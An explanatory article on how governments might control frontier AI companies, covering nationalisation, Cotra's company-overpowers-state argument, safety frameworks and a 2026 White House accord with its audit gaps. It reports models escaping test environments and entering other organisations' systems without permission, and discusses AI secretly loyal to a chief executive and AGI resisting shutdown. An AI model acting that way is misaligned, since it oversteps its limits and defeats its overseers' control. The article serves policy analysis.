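# Government control of artificial general intelligence and the role of technology companies

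## What it would mean for a state to control AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than the best people in nearly every field. Several private companies are trying to build such systems, and most of the leading ones are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Such AI would affect espionage, military planning, biological weapons and the running of whole economies. Many people therefore want governments to be able to reliably control its development, while others think a government with that much control is the greater danger.

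Strategic control means a state's reliable ability to know what companies are building and to decide who trains, holds, releases and uses it. This does not depend on ownership, because a government can own a company without understanding what its engineers have made, and can stop a product launch without owning any shares.

### The life of a model

The decisions a state might want to make arise at different points in a model's life, so it helps to follow one model from the start. The example here is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

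State control of AGI begins with compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Chips are physical, expensive and made by very few firms, so officials can count them more easily than anything that comes later. A state can decide who may train models by requiring a licence for large training runs, rationing chips, or refusing to export them. The United States has refused to export its best chips to China since 2022.

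During training, computers process vast amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. The weights take months of work and enormous expense to produce, but a thief could carry them away on a few hard drives, so a state may want a say in who keeps them and how securely.

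A company's own staff usually use a new model first, to write code and help with research on its successor. The public sees little of this stage. If AI systems come to do most AI research, this stage may be the most important one, because the very fast progress that could result, known as an intelligence explosion, might happen entirely inside one company. A government that looked only at finished products would find out late, so it would want pre-release access, the chance to use or test a model before its public launch.

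The next step is release. The company can sell access while keeping the weights on its own or a cloud provider's machines, or it can admit only chosen customers. It can also publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and no government can recall. Release authority is the power to decide whether and when any of this happens. Anthropic used this authority in 2026 when it withheld its model Mythos from the public and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, interprets that choice as the company conceding that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

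The company selling a model sets its permitted uses through terms of service, which a military buyer may not accept. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over the company's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A company's owners indirectly influence all these decisions, because they choose the directors, who choose the executives who make them.

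### How the question arose

In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that machine learning would disrupt economies, armies and the pace of science so badly that governments would have to act. He listed nine measures a state could take, roughly in order of how often states had already taken them. Five help domestic industry: funding research, setting standards, subsidising venture capital, investing directly in companies and buying from them. Three block foreign takeovers, investments or partnerships. Only the last, nationalisation, takes companies away from the people who run them. Hogarth expected states to use the measures towards the end of the list much more.

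The main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. Hogarth asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and whether it might still buy the laboratory back. Still, Hogarth called nationalism dangerous and hoped that AI would eventually become a global public good, somewhat like GPS, run by a non-profit global body. That would probably happen only after a period of national rivalry.

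Apart from a general entry on standards and regulation, the list has nothing about testing a model or deciding on its release. In 2018 people were debating which country would have the laboratory.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI company, forecast in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the online series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner was mainly describing what he expected to happen, and thought the project need not involve literal nationalisation.

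The disputes of 2026 have been about particular models and powers. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which invites but does not require companies to give the government pre-release access for 30 days. In the same month, two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Opinion has since become more polarized. Adam Thierer argued against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By the end of October, Ackerman (2026) had called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Senator Bernie Sanders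 and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, six days after news of that proposal, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that six technology executives' signatures appear next to the president's. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. In federal documents, "Super Intelligence" therefore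 arguably includes an email spam filter, which is very different from the superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

Older rules, contracts and grants are exempt from the change, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. Giella found that federal websites still mix the two terms, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The order gave no agency new power over AI companies, but it means that readers of US documents from late 2026 have to check which sense of the word the writer meant.

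### A ladder of control

The Cairo Review analysis of the United States divides the range between cooperation and outright seizure into stages, and predicts that officials will move through them gradually toward seizure.

At the lowest stage, visibility, the government learns what companies are doing through mandatory reporting, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters and incident reports. The leading companies already agree to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, evaluate their systems. In October 2026, a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

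The next form of control is conditional permission, in which officials get access to training runs and a say in whether certain models are released. They may require the company to limit a dangerous capability to vetted users, or forbid it to publish the weights.

At the stage of operational integration, the company becomes part of the national defence system. It runs classified development projects, depends on military and intelligence contracts, and takes government direction on how to allocate its computing capacity. In return, it may get priority for chips and electricity. Seizure, or hard nationalisation, is the strongest form of control, and the government would use it only if all the weaker forms had proved unsatisfactory or there was a crisis.

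The Cairo Review names four triggers that could push Washington up to operational integration or past it:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in cyberattack, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer says that general release is unsafe.
- Officials lose visibility, because they learn of a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it independently.
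- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access, along with the right to override the company.
- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has joined frontier models to its military systems in a threatening way.

It gives Beijing a separate set, which includes a company that becomes indispensable while resisting state guidance.

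A government that has only weak means of seeing what companies do is more likely to be surprised, and surprise is one of the things that leads it to tighten control quickly. Even opponents of state control may therefore have a reason to accept light reporting duties, which may be the least burdensome way for a company to reduce the risk of stricter controls. This is an inference, though, and officials might equally use what they learn to justify asking for more.

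The stages also may not come in order, so the ladder works better as a list of kinds of power than as a timetable. The Cairo Review itself reports that Anthropic had engineers working inside the National Security Agency in 2026, which looks like operational integration, while testing before release was still voluntary. Governments also reverse steps they have taken. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private firms to serve national defence, to make developers report safety-test results. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

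### Soft and hard nationalisation

Soft nationalisation is growing state control over AI companies that stay in private hands. Hard nationalisation is a state taking ownership or direct command of an AI company. Soft nationalisation can also be seen as a set of measures, each ranging from mild to severe, that a government can combine as a situation seems to demand. Most of these measures have precedents in other American industries.

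| Lever | Mild form | Severe form | US precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Regular reports to an agency | Permanent inspectors inside the company | Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants |
| Management | Government advisers | Directors and executives whom the state appoints | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Development | Disclosure of large training runs | Licences, or a ban above a set size | Approval of new medicines before sale |
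| Staff | Security clearances | Limits on travel, or state employment | Travel restrictions in the Manhattan Project |
| Shares | A minority stake | A majority stake or full purchase | General Motors, 2009; Conrail, 1976 |

This picture explains less than the ladder about why a government would act, but it better fits the untidy situation in 2026. A state can use one lever heavily and another not at all. For example, it can require researchers to hold security clearances but have no say over what their employer releases. The shares lever also allows different degrees of control. A holding of 10 to 25 per cent gives some influence, while a "golden share", a special class of share that carries a veto over major decisions, can let a government block those decisions without holding a majority or having any responsibility for running the business.

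The term "soft nationalisation" can be applied too broadly. Banks and drug makers need licences and undergo inspections, but hardly anyone calls them nationalised. If the term covers every reporting duty, it conveys little and may frighten people who would happily accept such a duty if it were simply called reporting. It is most useful when officials take over choices that normally define a business, such as whom it may serve or when it may launch a product.

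Both pictures treat outright takeover as a last resort. The Cairo Review points to unresolved questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law, and to the companies' deep involvement in cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products. It concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way in the United States, while hard nationalisation remains an option for a crisis. A centralised project, in which one organisation led or authorised by the state does all the most advanced development in a country or alliance, may or may not involve a takeover, since a government could arrange one by contract without changing ownership.

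### When control is reliable

A state may have a means of controlling AGI, but that control is reliable only if the state knows enough, has legal authority, can act in time and is itself accountable. A weakness in any one of these can make the others ineffective.

To know enough to control AGI, a state needs more than company reports, which are only as reliable as the company's candour and tests. It needs people who can check those reports, and they need to see models in internal use as well as those about to go on sale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on faith in institutions when it could ask for verifiable evidence.

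In June 2026, the government directed a temporary restriction on Anthropic's model Fable 5 over a reported way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review finds no clear answer to who had the legal authority to decide whether such a model should be released, delayed or changed. Company staff, intelligence agencies, White House officials and a cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, seem to have improvised. Informal pressure can work for a while, and several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access whatever the June order says. But without a law behind it, that expectation holds only until a company decides it is worth refusing or an administration loses interest.

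To control AGI, a state would also have to act in time. A training run takes months and copying a set of weights may take hours, while a statute can take years. States can sometimes move quickly once they start. Hogarth's example is the Manhattan Project, which employed nobody in 1941 and more than 100,000 people within three years. The 18-day outage that Rasser describes suggests that Washington can act fast against a model too, but that action was so broad that it cut off users all over the world. A state would therefore need milder measures ready to use.

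Being answerable is a condition of state control as well as a matter of justice, because a government that met the other three conditions but answered to nobody would have handed control of AGI to whichever officials happened to be in office. Courts, legislators and the public need some way to find out what those officials decided and to reverse it. This need can conflict with the other conditions. Secret evaluation can teach a government a great deal without revealing a model's weaknesses to attackers, but it also leaves outsiders unable to judge whether an intervention was justified. In the Fable 5 case, the government gave no specifics in public, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The Cairo Review expects opaque interventions to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive to customers outside the United States, because Washington cannot switch them off.

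## The argument that AI companies could outgrow governments

One argument for state control is about power more than accidents. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a single AI company could become stronger than the government it answers to, even if its AI does exactly what the company wants. With a last step that Cotra does not take, the argument goes roughly like this:

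1. The leading AI companies are only a few months apart.
2. Once AI systems do most AI research, progress will speed up so much that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous lead in capability.
3. Governments will need AI to defend themselves against AI, and eventually only the leader's AI will be good enough.
4. The leading company could then overpower the state, either by selling it AI that secretly serves the company or by keeping the AI to itself and developing weapons with it.
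5. No private company should have that power.
6. State control would prevent this without creating an equally bad danger.

The conclusion is that governments should take reliable control of frontier AI before AI systems take over the research. Cotra accepts the first five premises with some hedging, because several depend on how fast progress becomes. Without the sixth premise, the conclusion would be only that somebody should stop the company from getting that far.

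### Whether a short lead can become a long one

Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Test scores from later in 2026 fit this. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google's new model at 53 on an index of general ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous large model, from more than seven months earlier, scores 30. So a company can fall well behind and recover within a year, at least while research continues at roughly its present pace. But the index only covers models that companies sell or are starting to sell. The models they keep for their own researchers matter more to this argument, and the gaps between those could be larger.

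AI could speed up research by adding a huge number of researchers. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out that training a model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that once the model is trained, a company can run many copies of it in parallel. If the model were as good at research as the best few people in the company, running these copies would be like hiring hundreds of thousands of researchers of that calibre.

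This speedup can widen a company's lead. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and A's research becomes ten times faster on the day its AI takes over the work. B, still moving at today's pace, needs three months to reach the same point. In that time A makes as much progress as it would in thirty months at today's pace, so its lead grows from three months of such progress to thirty. If B then speeds up tenfold as well, the lead stays at thirty months of progress at today's pace, although B is still only three calendar months behind.

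In general, A's new lead equals its old lead multiplied by A's speed and divided by B's speed while B is catching up.

| A's research speed | B's speed while catching up | A's lead when B reaches the same point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times ordinary | Ordinary | 30 ordinary months |
| 10 times | 2 times | 15 |
| 10 times | 5 times | 6 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 3 |
| 2 times | Ordinary | 6 |
| 1.2 times | Ordinary | 3.6 |

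Thirty months of progress at the ordinary pace is about the gap between the models of mid-2024 and those of December 2026. That is a big difference, although it's hard to say how much military or political power it would bring.

B's speed matters as much as A's. A tenfold speed-up gives A no new advantage if B gets the same boost at the same time, which could happen if A sells its best model, if A's researchers take their ideas to B, or if B steals the weights. The example also assumes that A's speed stays constant. If it doubled every month, from ten to twenty to forty, A would make seventy ordinary months of progress while B caught up. If it halved every month, because the easy discoveries ran out or A lacked the chips to run its experiments, A would make 17.5 months of progress. Nobody knows which of these three paths is most realistic, and Cotra claims only "a good chance" that the leader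 would pull far ahead.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

The companies certainly intend to automate research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company is building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). Anthropic has described its own progress in that direction in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had coding agents that could write whole files. Claude, Anthropic's model, now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, and the amount of code per person has risen eightfold, as the DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which means AI helping to build better AI.)

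Producing eight times as much code would speed up research by less than eight times, though. Suppose that writing code takes up half of a research project and becomes eight times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The project would then take a half plus a sixteenth of its old time, so the research would go about 1.8 times faster. A three-month lead would become the equivalent of a little over five months, which is hardly enough to overpower a state. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over nearly all the work, including choosing which experiments to run and judging what the results mean.

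The most direct assessment, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44 to 91 per cent between April and September, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

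A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains and faster releases. He did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

The two statements may be compatible. The report was about Argon, and Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by the time of the interview. AI could also help a lot with debugging, tuning and releasing products without yet speeding up the underlying research. "A major factor" is too vague to put into the table above. Google also has an interest in both messages, since a safety report can reassure governments and an interview with a financial newspaper can impress investors.

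There is also some evidence that AI still cannot do the hardest part of research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, and results like this can go out of date quickly.

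A large speed-up is still a forecast. But it would start out of public view, so even someone who thinks a tenfold speed-up is unlikely could reasonably want a government to know how companies use AI in their own research.

### From a lead in AI to power over a state

Cotra expects governments to depend on AI because AI will create threats that people can't handle alone. AI can already find a huge range of weaknesses in important software, so developers need AI to find and repair them first. Auditors may need it to spot subtle, high-speed fraud, and police may need it to deal with drones that can hunt people down. Eventually every country's armed forces would rely on AI for protection against everyone else's.

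Governments wouldn't necessarily have to rely on a single company's AI. They would have to only if the second-best AI were inadequate, which seems more plausible in some fields than in others. In software, an attacker may need only one weakness that the defender's AI missed, so having the best AI could matter enormously. In drone warfare, a country also needs factories, fuel and trained crews, and having plenty of these might make up for somewhat worse software.

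Kapoor and colleagues object to the idea of a sudden takeover. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will transform only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see existing institutions as an important source of stability, but think they need serious reform. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes can kill people.

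This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or courts in a year. It's a weaker reply to Cotra, because the scenario requires very little of society to change. One company has to use its own AI for research in its own data centres, with no customers to persuade and few regulators to satisfy. Slow adoption elsewhere could make things worse, since a government that took decades to adopt AI would struggle to control a company that ran on it.

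A more direct objection is that states control the courts, the police and the power supplies. Data centres are large buildings at known addresses, most of them connected to a public grid, and executives can go to prison. Anthropic's response to a US government order in June 2026 shows that the company was not stronger than the state. The government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company disabled them for every customer, starting an 18-day outage, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

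But Washington could do without those models. If instead the army, the police and the electricity grid all ran on one company's AI, cutting off the company would also disable the country's own defences. And if the company had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the officials giving the order would be relying on systems designed to serve their opponent. Cotra compares this to a government run by foreign double agents.

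The other route, in which the company keeps its AI to itself and develops weapons, looks harder. Most weapons need materials, factories and tests, which a competent intelligence service ought to notice. Cyberweapons are the exception, because a company could develop them entirely inside its own data centres. Bengio lists cyberattacks, political influence and military force as ways in which the first holder of superintelligence might stop everyone else from catching up, and calls this a major threat to the sovereignty of states. Bengio says democracy has depended on people being able to talk to one another and organise, so that no single person could easily defeat a majority, but superintelligence might end that.

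Governments may intervene before AI companies outgrow them. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader named Linch argued that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what frontier AI is loyal to and when companies may release it. Given how Washington acted in 2026, this seems at least as plausible as a company quietly outgrowing the state. Nationalisation would replace the danger of a company becoming too powerful with the danger of a government abusing AI, which Linch also found concerning.

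### Companies that already act like states

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argue that technology companies have for years held the kind of power in their own domains that once belonged only to states. They call this order "technopolar". Ian Bremmer is a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman was running the AI company Inflection at the time. They argue that outside China, which has integrated its technology companies into the state, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who gets access and where people may use them. They add that only these companies understand most of what they are building.

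The claim about understanding has held up better than the claim about sovereignty. A company that sets the rules for its users has real power over them, but in June the US government decided who could use Anthropic's best models. Companies make these decisions for as long as governments let them. Still, a government that cannot judge a model for itself must either trust the company's account of it or act bluntly, as the US did in June.

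Unlike advocates of state control, Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that companies should take part in international summits and sign the agreements, while states keep a final veto over policy. This would suit companies such as Suleyman's, although he and Bremmer warn governments against capture by industry. They also take seriously the possibility that small developers and open-weight models will overtake the big companies and AI will spread out of everyone's control, which is the opposite of Cotra's scenario. Taking charge of three or four leading companies would prepare a government well for Cotra's scenario but badly for this one.

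Bremmer and Suleyman concede that the companies may lack the legitimacy that comes from democracy or from providing public goods. That is itself a reason for state control, because voters can't remove a company's board as they can a government. The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), calling it deeply wrong that nearly all of humanity has no part in the discussion about whether to build AGI.

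The objection that AI companies have no mandate from voters doesn't depend on any forecast about research speeds, so it is more robust than the rest of the case. Most people accept that other powerful companies lack such a mandate because laws and competition limit what those companies can do, but the objection gets stronger as those limits weaken. Control by a national government would only partly answer it, since American voters are a small minority of the people whom American AI would affect.

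### Other national security grounds

A government might also want control because of what AGI could do in anyone's hands. Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. What would the government do? Mitre works at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, and drew on a paper written with a colleague, Joel Predd. They set out five problems:

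- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give its first holder a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what wins wars, for example by favouring those who hide over those who search, and so alter the balance of power between states.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" and take people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
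- **Artificial entities.** AGI might act so independently that it becomes an actor on the world stage, and might resist being turned off.
- **Instability.** States and companies racing for AGI might stumble into conflict, partly because they misjudge how close a rival is.

Only some of these problems favor state control. Wonder weapons do, since few people would want a company to be the only holder of one. The danger from nonexperts is a reason to control what a company releases, which a government could do without running the company. On systemic shifts, Mitre notes that in military history adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. This suggests that a government should worry less about who owns the best laboratory than about whether its own forces can use the laboratory's technology. State control could make instability worse if rivals saw it as preparation for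 war.

Mitre also warned that progress on one of these risks could unintentionally worsen another, as NSI reported in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Bengio similarly worries that racing to reach AGI before an adversary would increase both the threat to democracy and the chance of losing control of the AI. In testimony to the Senate, Mitre offered the five problems as a checklist for judging the Pentagon's next defence strategy, and did not ask for control over companies.

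The risk of theft is a more practical reason for government involvement. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that AI models are far easier to copy than any physical weapon, citing Meta's Llama-1, which leaked online in March 2023, about a week after its release. Aguirre expects a powerful state to try to steal a rival's AGI and to destroy it if that fails, and thinks that private organisations in particular would struggle to prevent either. A company can hire good security staff, but it has no intelligence service to warn it about foreign spies. Bengio suggests partnerships in which companies do most frontier work under a secure government umbrella and turn the safe parts into commercial products.

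This argument is strong for state help but weaker for state command, because a government could vet staff, share intelligence and set security standards while the company kept making its own decisions. Moving the work inside government would not rule out theft either, since Soviet spies got bomb designs out of the Manhattan Project. The fear of theft also partly conflicts with Cotra's scenario. If weights are easy to steal, the leader will find it hard to stay thirty ordinary months ahead, because the thief gets the leader's speed as well. Someone who makes both arguments should probably say which danger they think is more likely.

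### Whether state control would help

Cotra's remedies stop well short of a government takeover. Cotra considers keeping several companies at a similar level, but this would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race would leave each of them less time for safety work. Cotra prefers two rules. The first would require companies to let anyone buy the models they use internally. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise.

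The lead-time table shows why the rule on selling might work. If A has to sell the model that makes its research ten times faster, and B's research speeds up fivefold as a result, A's lead is six ordinary months instead of thirty. But some models are too dangerous for general sale, which is how Anthropic treated Mythos in 2026, and the rule would force a company with such a model to sell it anyway or stop using it. An exception for dangerous models would cover exactly the models that give the leader its advantage.

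Training models to obey the law avoids that problem, but it depends on being able to tell what a model is really loyal to. Cotra says both rules would need a third party to check compliance. The third party need not be a government, but its inspectors would need a legal right of access. Even these modest remedies therefore need the state to compel companies to open up their internal work, which most governments could not do in 2026.

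Aguirre rejects the idea that any of this would give a state control over AGI. In the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on the race between companies and nations, Aguirre writes that the racers assume, without saying so, that whoever builds AGI will control it and gain power from it. Aguirre expects AGI to absorb power instead. By comparison, a chief executive whose entire staff worked a hundred times faster than the executive could approve decisions but could hardly follow them, and would soon be agreeing to whatever the staff proposed. With superintelligence, Aguirre says, a person would be like a fern in charge of General Motors, and writing the fern's wishes into the company's rules would make no difference. Presidents and generals would be in the same position as executives.

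*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that something like this has already begun, and that some advanced AI systems are now centres of power in themselves as well as tools of existing institutions. That seems premature, because a company can quickly switch these systems off.

Aguirre's objection would be weaker if people learned to make AI reliably obedient. Aguirre accepts that complete obedience is conceivable but says that nobody knows how to achieve it, and admits that the formal results about uncontrollability are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics. The fern analogy also assumes a company with aims of its own. If AGI aimed only to carry out instructions, it would matter much less that humans are slower, and who gives the instructions would matter as much as Cotra thinks. But if AGI had aims of its own, nationalising the AI company would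 not give the government control over them.

Aguirre still wants governments to take drastic action. Under the proposal, states would set hard limits on the compute anyone may use to train or run AI, agree on them internationally, and enforce them through the few firms that make the chips. This would give states control over whether AGI exists at all, at a stage when officials have physical hardware to count. If Aguirre is right, a government gains very little by taking over a company that has already built AGI, because it needed to act before the training run.

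## What companies decide for themselves

Aguirre wants governments to step in before a training run begins. In 2026, by contrast, the US government mostly let companies decide what to train, how to test it and usually when to release it, and asked them to promise to be careful. This approach leaves a government with very little control, and the result depends heavily on the rules that companies write for themselves.

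### How a company safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do if its models become dangerous. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Most frameworks work similarly.

The company first defines a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. A typical threshold is the ability to seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Before release, the company tests the model for this ability. Its staff might ask the model hard laboratory questions, or have novices plan a weapon, some with the model's help and some with only a search engine, and compare the plans. If the model crosses the threshold, the company has to add particular safeguards, such as filters that block answers about weapons and stronger security around the weights.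 Senior executives then review the results and decide whether to release the model.

The tests are often inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. In November 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

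Companies can also change their frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the competitor. The provision is understandable, because a company that holds back alone loses customers and may not make the world much safer. But it also gives the least careful leading company some influence over how careful the others are.

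A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds. So each company still decides what counts as dangerous, designs the test and interprets the result.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, are not on the list.

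The accord followed a series of accidents during model testing. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had got out of their test environments.

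The signatories promised four layers of controls. They set no dates in September but added some at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it added in December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
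| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | To form the team by 31 December |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent body assess whether the controls work | To hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports from the other layers and see that problems get fixed | To aim for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

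The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). It applies "during training and deployment". It is unclear whether deployment includes a company's own use of a model for research, the stage that matters most to Cotra's argument.

The second and third layers have a subtler weakness. The internal team and the outside auditor both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak filter worked as designed. The accord would be much stronger if auditors also had to judge whether the controls were good enough.

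The board committee is the only layer above management, so its ability to check management depends heavily on how independent its members are. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. Even independent directors usually answer to shareholders, who might well prefer an early release.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. A company that breaks the accord breaks its word but faces no set legal consequence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also compared the accord to a constitution. That comparison seems generous, since people can go to court over a constitution. US consumer law might offer an indirect legal route, because it forbids companies to deceive the public about what they do, but a court would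 have little basis for judging whether a company had kept a promise of "robust" controls.

The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text is compatible with both views, because it says that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

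The December dates make the accord easier to check, but they are not firm. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the White House said that the companies "will aim" to meet them and set no penalty for missing them. The companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. Nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to cover.

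The accord also gives no outsider the power to stop a release. An auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the board committee, but the company could still launch the model. The Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It still warned in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." The companies may take this warning seriously because of what Washington did to Anthropic's models in June. If so, fear of improvised government action influences them more than the accord does.

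### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, thinks the audit promise has a large gap. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

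Desai gives the example of a developer that hires an auditor for a narrow review and gets a favourable report. If the auditor helped design the controls, it is partly judging its own work. If the biggest risks were outside the scope of the review, customers could mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work.

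Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from rules like these, but the gap in the accord's wording exists regardless. Strict accreditation might also shut out small research groups that know more about AI models than accountants do. Desai partly addresses this by saying that evaluation needs both technical and auditing skills.

Desai credits the assurance profession with spending decades on its standards for independence. In American financial auditing, some of the pressure for those standards came from outside the profession. Accountants largely supervised themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded the next year by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but there is no equivalent for AI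 auditors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

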